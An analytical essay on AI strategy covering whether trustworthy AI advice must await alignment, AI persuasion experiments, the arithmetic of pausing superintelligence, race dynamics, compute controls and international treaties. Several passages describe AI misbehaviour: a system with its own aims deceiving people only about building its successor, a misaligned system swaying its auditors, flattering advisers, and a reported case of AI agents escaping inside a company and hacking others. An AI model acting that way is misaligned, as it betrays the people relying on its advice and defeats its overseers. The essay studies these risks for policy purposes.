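For everyday decisions, an adviser is worth having if it is right about 76% of the time. For an irreversible decision, it has to be almost as reliable as an autonomous system would have to be, because catching half of the bad advice only halves an enormous loss. For 76% to be enough there too, people would have to catch all but one in 400 pieces of bad advice. The objection that good AI advice has to wait for alignment is therefore mostly wrong about everyday decisions but mostly right about irreversible ones.

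If a government wrongly follows an AI's advice to delay building superintelligence, it loses time but can reconsider later, whereas if it wrongly follows advice to go ahead, it may never get that chance. A moderately reliable adviser's warnings could therefore justify more tests or a delay, but its reassurances would not justify proceeding. Officials would still need to watch for false warnings, because a company could use them against its rivals and people would eventually learn to ignore the adviser.

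The calculation also assumes that bad advice turns up at random. This is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for deception, because a system with its own aims could forecast grain harvests accurately and mislead people only about whether to build its successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI forecasters could earn trust on questions whose answers people later learn, and that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to verify. A good record shows that a system is competent, but not that it will be honest on those harder questions.

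Weaker models would reduce this danger, since a system that can't plan a long deception is unlikely to carry one out. Leong thinks that wise advisers might run on relatively weak models, because the wisest people aren't all extremely intelligent. He adds that this may ease worries about alignment if smaller models are easier to control, which he calls "plausible, but unclear". In Carlsmith's terms, such an adviser only has to fall within developers' existing safety range. But it also has to be clever enough to tell people something they don't already know.

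### How persuasive are current systems?

Checking advice protects people only if they can resist a convincing case for a bad conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of persuasive power, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which either a person or an AI tried to persuade them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

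AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, versus 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

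The debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the experiment measured only how far opinions moved, not whether the positions were right. So a minister's finding an AI's argument convincing is weak evidence that the advice is good. In the calculation above, a very persuasive adviser raises both *h* and *m*, which brings people closer to following everything it recommends. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a version of this risk, in which a misaligned system influences the people who audit it.

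Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. An adviser that writes briefly and slowly would give people more opportunity to think. But those coached debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so brevity doesn't make bad advice harmless. Knowing more about the issue protected people only modestly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

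An official with a week, a staff and access to the original documents is better able to judge AI advice than someone in a 14-minute chat. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work attributed this mainly to the relevant facts the AI supplied. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know how persuasive AI is may become stubborn and reject good advice along with bad.

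It is unclear whether the market will reward honest advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users with a free choice will prefer honest and reliable models. Goldhaber is less sure, since even in his optimistic scenario the average user might still like being told that their questions are insightful. He relies on responsible developers to build advisers that serve the interests users would endorse on reflection.

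### Could aligned AI supply the wisdom later?

The alignment-first claim suggests that people don't need to improve their judgement now, because once they solve alignment, an aligned superintelligence can give them excellent advice on everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. But they describe several conditions under which waiting doesn't work.

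Some problems arise before superintelligent AI is available to help with them. For example, a group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. By the time superintelligence exists, they would control it, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

In other cases, the opportunity to act closes early. Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so they could bind themselves to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. Precedents can also persist. The last major space treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

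Preparation can also take years for reasons that better advice won't remove. Governments negotiate treaties slowly, politicians and chief executives hold office for years at a time, and the people in charge need background knowledge to understand an AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They also point out that officials often choose human advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, so officials may ignore good AI advice.

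Access to good AI advice might also be limited to the leaders of a few AI companies, who would then be hard to hold to account. Alignment doesn't solve this, because an aligned system does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend something foolish. Herd would like the first very capable systems to just follow instructions, which he considers safer and more likely than giving them a full set of human values. But in the discussion of *Imagining and building wise machines*, he expected that an instruction-following superintelligence would eventually fall into the wrong hands and receive terrible orders.

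The most important decision that people can't leave to an aligned superintelligence is whether to build superintelligence before they know how to align it. By the time an aligned superintelligence could advise them, somebody would already have made that decision.

### How much can people postpone?

Some AI strategy researchers have since made a stronger case for postponing work. They expect AI to multiply humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though it could take anywhere from one and a half to fifteen. If so, most of today's research on questions that people won't face until after that point would add very little. They want researchers to concentrate on decisions that will come sooner, and they list the alignment of superintelligence among the subjects that can mostly wait. They make an exception for alignment research on whether early systems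 are safe enough to trust with later problems.

A critic of this argument agreed that future AI help reduces the value of present work, but thought that how much depends on how certain that help is. A 50% chance that AI will overtake a piece of research cuts the research's expected value by about half. The research can still come out ahead of other projects, since the best project in one field is often more than twice as good as the best in another.

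The critic then considered how to divide work among subjects, assuming that doubling the work already done on a subject halves the value of the next unit. On that assumption, a subject with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as an equally important subject with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth. The critic doubted that the chance would often be higher than 90%, because outside researchers may not have access to the best systems, and AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. One of the proponents replied that the chance could be higher for some questions, and that anyone preparing for a world without AI help should plan for that world specifically.

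Another commenter noted that the argument works best for pure thinking. Building a political coalition or a system for monitoring dangerous diseases takes time however good the analysis is. The same is true of the agreements and institutions people would need to hold back a dangerous AI system.

### Which improvements depend on alignment?

People can improve their judgement a good deal without trusting an AI adviser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that government agencies pay more for technical experts and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. People could also agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, to avoid arguing about whether it has started while it is under way. These measures are slow, which is why the circularity argument begins with speed,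 but they require no progress on alignment.

AI tools depend on alignment to different degrees. People can compare a forecasting system's predictions with what happens, follow a fact checker's references to the original sources, and examine a proposed agreement before they sign it. Such tools need enough alignment to limit flattery and bias, but they can be useful well before anyone has methods that work on superintelligence. Advice does have to wait for those methods if nobody can check it and the decision it informs is irreversible.

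Some improvements that don't depend on alignment still have deadlines. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would need to do this soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI can do their jobs.

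## Would wise actors slow down until the methods exist?

The slow-down reply rests on the prediction that people with good judgement would hold back dangerous systems until somebody knows how to align them. In practice, rivals might cheat or hide their projects, but Carlsmith's essay of March 2026 considers an idealised case in which restraint works whenever people choose it. Every developer that matters stops, people decide rationally when to start and end the pause, and the only bad effect is the delay itself.

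During a delay, people would go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before anyone builds one. Carlsmith still expects that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe.

### What a year of waiting costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year. He also assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe (an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century.

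Carlsmith then assumes, in favour of haste, that safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in risk from misaligned AI outweighs what people lose by waiting. He estimates that the risk must fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the aim is to protect civilisation or the people now alive.

For example, suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, which gives each person an 80% chance of surviving. Someone who waits a year has a 99.25% chance of living to see the launch. To be no worse off, they need the launch to have an 80.6% chance of success (0.8/0.9925), so the year has to reduce the risk by about 0.6 points. For civilisation, with its background risk of 0.1%, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. If the launch risk were 50%, the required reductions would be smaller,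 at about 0.4 and 0.05 points, because people who die while waiting would lose only an even chance of a good outcome.

Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily meet this threshold, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years", since researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He worries most that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if weaker AI systems helped more people to make biological weapons. But weaker AI might also improve medicine, which would make waiting less harmful.

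The same arithmetic weakens the case some campaigners make for a pause. If the remaining risk is 1% and another year of research would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points, civilisation loses more by waiting than it gains. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus. He would prefer restraint that applies anew at each level of capability, with standards developers can meet.

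### Roulette or surgery?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does a similar calculation and mostly arrives at shorter delays. Bostrom knows the danger well, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to it. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy. He compares it instead to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation but will also die without it, and can wait for a better surgeon only as long as the heart keeps working.

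Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for separate work. He assumes these people have an average of 40 years left. A safe superintelligence might keep their annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch it now or never, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would give people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

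Waiting for research to reduce the risk is usually better than either extreme. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks, assuming that research removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year:

| Reduction in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
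| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate speed, and mostly when the starting risk is high. Very fast research soon makes the system safe, so a long wait is unnecessary, while very slow research means that waiting achieves little and leads to more deaths.

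Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a complete system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is when the 25% rate ends. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

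The "swift" part can mean going faster than developers otherwise would. In a scenario where the technology is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than if nobody hurried or paused. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58, and Bostrom reckons older people should generally want an earlier launch because they are less likely to live through a long delay. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

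His plan also assumes that developers can safely study a finished system before deploying it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents were far from superintelligent. But if a much stronger system could escape while researchers were studying it, a pause just before deployment would come too late.

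### Why the two answers differ

Bostrom and Carlsmith use different death rates. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant risk of 2.5% a year (1/40). Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, though he says he has not fully traced the discrepancy. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith, since it comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. The discrepancy arises because death rates rise steeply with age. Over several decades, most of today's adults would grow old, so an average rate nearer 2.5% would make sense. For a delay of a few years, however, a 2.5% rate overstates deaths about threefold.

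The effect on the best delay is large. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

(*d* − *d*′)/(*d* + *r*)

where *d* is the annual background risk before superintelligence, *d*′ is the same risk afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk of a failed launch. If research removes 10% of that risk each year, *r* is about 0.105. With Bostrom's values of 0.025 for *d* and 1/1,400 for *d*′, the right moment to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. Someone who starts at 20% gets there in eight months.

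The next table applies the same formula to Carlsmith's background risks. It sets *d*′ to zero, because Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence would remove those risks entirely.

| Starting risk | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%) | Carlsmith's rate of existential catastrophe (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 10 years | 29 years |
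| 50% | 9 years | 19 years | 38 years |
| Risk at launch | 19% | 7% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades, so they aren't forecasts. They show how much the answer depends on what people want to protect. The last column is for someone who cares only whether civilisation survives to enjoy a long future, and gives no weight to the individuals who die in the meantime. Most people care about both, so their answers would fall between the last two columns.

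Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk. But even counting future generations does not justify waiting for certainty. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

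The case for waiting also depends on how much people would gain from superintelligence. Suppose it would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because ageing proves hard to cure. If the choice is between building it now and never building it, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33%. In the timing formula, someone with a starting risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of it each year should wait almost eleven years instead of eight months. Much of Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends on the assumption of 1,400 years of life.

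In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several people attacked the paper's decision to leave out future generations. One compared it to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. This critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the perspective as the whole of ethics, but thought it could be part of a more complicated view and was worth analysing separately.

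Another commenter thought the perspective was close to how most people behave. Birth rates are falling, political debate is nearly all about people now alive, and when Schubert and colleagues asked in the plainest way, survey participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. If that is how most people behave, a government that understood the risks perfectly and served its voters faithfully might still wait less time than Carlsmith would like. Going by the middle column, it would still wait years if it thought the risk was 20% or more and research was making steady progress.

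### What if a rival rushes?

So far the calculations have treated humanity as a single decision-maker. Carlsmith also considers two countries, each of which could rush to build superintelligence first. From your country's point of view, the chance of extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if your rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%.

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith argues that it can instead be a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who expects the other to leave is better off hunting a hare.

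Which game the race resembles depends on how much you value each outcome. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 100 to you, a world with shared leadership 70, a world led by your rival 40, and extinction 0. (The extinction risks used here are Carlsmith's, but these values are invented.) If neither side rushes, your expected value is 0.9 × 70 = 63. If only you rush, it is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and if only your rival rushes, it is 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both rush and each is equally likely to finish first, it is the average of 50 and 16, which is 33.

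| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

You do better by matching your rival. If they hold back, holding back gives you a payoff of 63 rather than 50, and if they rush, rushing gives you 33 rather than 16. If your rival has the same payoffs, this is a stag hunt, in which neither side has a reason to change course alone once both are holding back or both are rushing. Holding back is the better choice as long as you think there is at least a 57% chance that your rival will do the same.

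Small changes can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If you valued a shared world at 50 instead of 70, mutual restraint would be worth 45 to you, and you would do better by rushing while your rival waited. The same happens if holding back lowers the risk of extinction only to 30%, because mutual restraint is then worth 49. So restraint is easier to agree on if people expect to use the time well.

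Other changes make restraint easier. Carlsmith points out that if both countries rush, each adds its own danger, because one project's alignment effort may fail even if the other's succeeds. If the two failures were independent and humanity needed both systems to be safe, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth 14, less than the 16 from holding back, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival does.

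Beliefs about the other side also matter. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to, leaders who tell everyone that their rival will certainly rush give the rival a reason to do so. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who think they might build a godlike machine and turn the world into a paradise, but consider it delusional to try to coordinate many people. It tentatively suggests that trying to slow some AI research is probably worthwhile, but mainly asks people to think before dismissing the idea.

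The stag hunt example shows only that two countries with competing interests don't necessarily need an outside authority to make restraint worthwhile. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real race is a stag hunt. A country whose leaders think the danger is imaginary would rush whatever its rival did, and wouldn't want an agreement for everybody to slow down.

### Does "wise" just mean "stops"?

The claim that wise actors would slow down is true by definition if "wise" means stopping when a system is unsafe. That definition leaves open whether a better informed government would behave differently. A fair test of the claim needs a definition of better judgement that doesn't mention stopping, such as forecasting risks more accurately or interpreting test results more honestly.

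The race between two countries provides such a test. Suppose a government thinks rushing carries only a 5% risk of extinction. If its rival holds back, it expects a payoff of 95 from rushing, more than the 70 it could get from even a perfectly safe shared world, so it rushes. If better evidence then convinces it that the risk is 50%, its expected payoff from rushing falls to 50, below the 63 it expects from mutual restraint, so it holds back. It changes course because it has a more accurate view of the danger. Its values stay the same, and the example doesn't define wisdom as stopping.

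But better judgement has to raise the government's estimate of the risk enough to change its decision. With these numbers, the government would still want to rush against a restrained rival unless it thought the risk was above 37%. If better forecasting raised its estimate from 5% to 30%, it would still rush, despite understanding the danger much better. Even at 50%, it would rush if it didn't trust its rival to hold back. So the government also needs to be able to coordinate with its rival, which negotiation and verification tools might help with.

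Even with better information, the risk that actors accept will depend on their values. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Bostrom's model provides an extreme example. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 99% risk of extinction and no further progress is in sight. People who care only about those now alive should never launch it. If a new technique then lowers the risk to 95%, which is below their limit of 97%, they launch immediately. Partial progress on alignment has then exposed humanity to a 95% risk of extinction that it would otherwise have avoided.

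Well-informed people also disagree about the size of the risk. According to Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity. Better judgement might change his mind or the minds of those who disagree with him. The slow-down reply therefore holds only if the danger is real as well as visible. If the risk were tiny, an actor with excellent judgement would rightly go ahead.

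Bostrom and Carlsmith do agree that decisions should depend on evidence. In one version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In others it shortens the pause, but people are better off with testing in all eight scenarios. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will respond to the results.

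Carlsmith's version of this is "building the brakes", which means making sure people can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Supporting this is a much smaller commitment than supporting a long pause, because people who prefer a short delay and people who prefer a long one can both see that an unexpected test failure might change their minds. It also seems more attainable than a general increase in wisdom, since it requires a government to agree in advance on what results would make it stop.

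### Those who expect alignment to fail

Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in 2023 and developed the argument with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue for restraint because they are pessimistic about alignment. Soares, the president of MIRI, was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment" and spent a decade on the technical problem. According to Exame, he gave up on that approach with this book. Soares compares humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. A tree might catch the bus on the way down, he argues, but the sensible thing is to stop before discussing the exact odds.

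Soares proposes that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two countries alone would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* describes an interview in which he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 50%. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to work instead on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

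MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its proposed international agreement, which has fifteen articles. Article I, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would forbid members to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory work towards it. Under Article II, governments would monitor any training run that uses more than 10²² elementary calculations and prohibit any that uses more than 10²⁴. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, would be 10²³.

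Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence now, but they don't say that people should give it up for ever. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aims to prevent it "under present conditions", and the title of MIRI's proposal refers to its "premature" creation. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They would use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that those people could solve alignment. This is an extreme form of the slow-down reply, since Yudkowsky and Soares want people to wait for a method and expect the wait to be very long.

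Their conclusion does not depend on giving great weight to future generations. Bostrom says they regard superintelligence as "almost certain doom". If they are right and research is making no progress, the best choice is never to launch, even in his own model, which counts only people now alive. So he disagrees with them mainly about how high the risk is and whether time would reduce it.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also argues that governments should urgently prohibit superintelligence, because there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping people in control. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that merely slowing down achieves nothing. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, he replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide prohibition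 would prevent extinction. Slowing down does achieve nothing if the extra time produces no safety progress, because the same disaster then happens later. But if each extra year reduces the risk by even half a percentage point, a delay has real value by Carlsmith's arithmetic.

These campaigners are only weak evidence of what governments would do with better judgement, because people who were already alarmed are more likely to become campaigners.

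People who agree on the danger and want everyone to pause can still disagree about what to do if others carry on. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi (2026) responds to Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who focus mainly on getting developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too.

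## Can those who want to slow down do so, and for how long?

Companies and governments that want to wait for reliable alignment methods can do so only if enough others also wait. Suppose *n* developers could build a dangerous system, and each independently holds back with probability *p*. The probability that they all hold back is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.9, this is 0.59 for five developers and 0.35 for ten. For a 90% chance that all ten hold back, each would need about a 99% chance of doing so.

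Longer waits lower the odds further. If each developer has a 90% chance of getting through a year without giving in, the chance that five developers all hold out is 59% for one year, 21% for three years and 7% for five.

Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If they all respond to the same evidence, or each waits because the others are waiting, the chance that all ten hold back could be as high as 0.9. But a group that relies on mutual trust can fall apart when one member leaves.

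### A law can turn ten decisions into two

A binding national rule makes one decision for every developer in the country. Take ten developers, five in each of two countries, and keep the 0.9 chance for any developer who is free to choose:

| Rules in force | Chance that all ten hold back |
|---|---|
| None in either country | 0.35 |
| Fully effective in one country, none in the other | 0.59 |
| An even chance of fully effective rules in each country | 0.63 |
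| Fully effective in both | 1 |

If each country has an even chance of adopting rules, the five developers in one country all hold back with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.795. The probability that both countries succeed, as they must, is about 0.63. This is slightly better than the 0.59 from a perfect law in one country alone, which would not restrain the five developers abroad.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about national laws than about treaties, though still fairly pessimistic about both. Governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies can't. They already require operators to show that nuclear power stations and airliners are safe. Carlsmith would make it illegal for an AI developer to take a dangerous step until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear standards.

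No government has that kind of authority over both the United States and China, and Carlsmith isn't sure people should want one, because it could abuse its power. States have to rely on treaties, international inspectors, export controls and threats instead. Hendrycks and colleagues hope rival countries will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that goes too far. Carlsmith finds this dangerously unstable, because it stops working once a country learns to protect its projects.

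Carlsmith answers people who think such cooperation is politically impossible with an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The example shows that governments can make enormous efforts against a threat they recognise. But the Allies were already under attack, and a halt to AI development has to begin before the disaster it is meant to prevent.

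### Inspectors can find chips

One great advantage governments have in enforcing a halt is that frontier AI needs a lot of rare and conspicuous hardware. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Developers install the chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which makes the data centres about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant.

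In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes legal limits on how much computation developers may use to train and run AI systems. Governments would first need a standard way to measure and report computation. Manufacturers could then build security features into the chips, much as they do with phones. Such a chip might report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until somebody renews its permission. Aguirre thinks governments can verify and enforce the limits because only a few companies make the hardware.

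A country could join an agreement and later expel the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks other members might need to enforce the agreement by threatening cyberattacks or military strikes, and could require members to build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. These measures would make cheating less attractive, but they could turn a dispute over inspections into a war between great powers.

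### Nobody can count algorithms

Better algorithms let researchers get the same result with less computing. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months. If the leading developer has paused and a secret project starts with equally good algorithms but 10% of the leader's computing, the project needs its algorithms to become ten times as efficient to catch up. At the estimated rate, that takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with 1% of the leader's computing needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

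The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year, though with wide uncertainty. The time to catch up depends heavily on the rate:

| How fast the computing needed falls | Project with 10% of the leader's computing | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
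| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Falls sixfold a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

If Epoch's rate were threefold instead of sixfold, the two projects would need 2.1 and 4.2 years. At tenfold, they would need one and two years.

These figures hold only if algorithms keep improving at their past rate. A real pause would probably slow that progress, because fewer people would work on algorithms and researchers would have less computing power for experiments. If progress ran at half speed, the secret project would need twice as long. But AI systems that do AI research could make progress faster than it has ever been.

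Controlling chips is useful even if nobody can stop the research. At the 8-month rate, the project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in 2.2 years, or in 1.3 years if it could also double its computing power every year.

Governments would also have to tighten any limit on training over time. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². At the 8-month rate, in about four and a half years a developer could do with 10²² calculations what takes 10²⁴ today. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would by then have to prohibit all the runs that the draft would only monitor.

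They could instead try to restrict the research itself. Carlsmith thinks this could work fairly well inside one country, since governments already deter other dangerous research by making it illegal. It would be much harder abroad. The Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons but could still run a huge weapons programme for years because the treaty had no effective means of verification. To be sure that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms, a government would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

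Countries that assume their rivals are secretly improving their algorithms may do the same, even if their leaders believe the research could kill everyone. Carlsmith worries that this hidden race would make countries trust each other less and abandon the limits on chips early, or never agree to them.

His best guess is that a large coalition could use controls on computing to prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps rather longer, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. This rules out some of the waits that looked best when restraint was assumed to be perfect, such as 29 years for someone who starts at a 20% risk and cares only about the survival of civilisation.

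### Who can approve the next step?

If a halt is to end once a system is safe enough, somebody has to decide when that is. Carlsmith thinks this is fairly simple within one country. A company that wants to build a more powerful system would give a regulator a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the system won't cause a catastrophe. The regulator would have no AI project of its own and would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in much the same way without building any.

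This is harder between rival states. Suppose an American project applies to an international body for approval. To judge the safety case, the body's staff would need to know a good deal about how the system works. If some staff came from China, or might secretly be working for it, the American government would expect the project's methods to leak. It would also suspect that China was running a hidden project that could use them.

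A leak of the leader's algorithms would shorten the pause for everybody. If those algorithms were a year ahead of everyone else's, a secret project with 10% of the computing would need 3.2 years to catch up instead of 2.2, because it would first have to make up the missing year. If the approval process leaked the algorithms, the project would need only 2.2 years.

Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leader would have to give up its advantage and would be worse off if the agreement collapsed. They could also agree to a ban with no approval procedure. Carlsmith concedes that a ban is simpler and might suit more of the people who want restraint, but he expects countries to be less willing to join one and thinks it would leave too little room for safety research. He hopes that AI tools might help inspectors check a system without learning its secrets, or that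 countries might find reviewers both sides trust, though neither solution exists yet.

### Restraint can put power in the wrong hands

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Some kinds of restraint carry little of this risk. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone, and a national regulator that approves other people's systems doesn't control them. The danger grows if countries merge their work into a single project, or if one country becomes strong enough militarily to force the rest to obey. The people who decide which systems are safe enough to build would then also own them.

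Governments could reduce this risk by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring those bodies to work openly and letting special powers expire. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power in whichever company or country won, and a slower pace might leave more time to protect checks and balances. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which effect is larger, but he warns that the balance of power can get worse during a pause, whereas technical knowledge is unlikely to go backwards.

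Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states, for example by regulating their own companies while those states don't, or by signing an agreement that gives those states time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety are often too quick to dismiss this risk. Some consider permanent dictatorship much less bad than extinction. Others doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, in which case it would matter little who built it first.

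That doubt connects the problem to alignment, because the better the prospects for alignment, the more a country can lose by letting a rival go ahead.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested dealing with both dangers through a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in AI, turn it into military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce restraint. But it would have to get ahead first, and would then hold the kind of concentrated power that worries Carlsmith most.

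### What developers did in 2026

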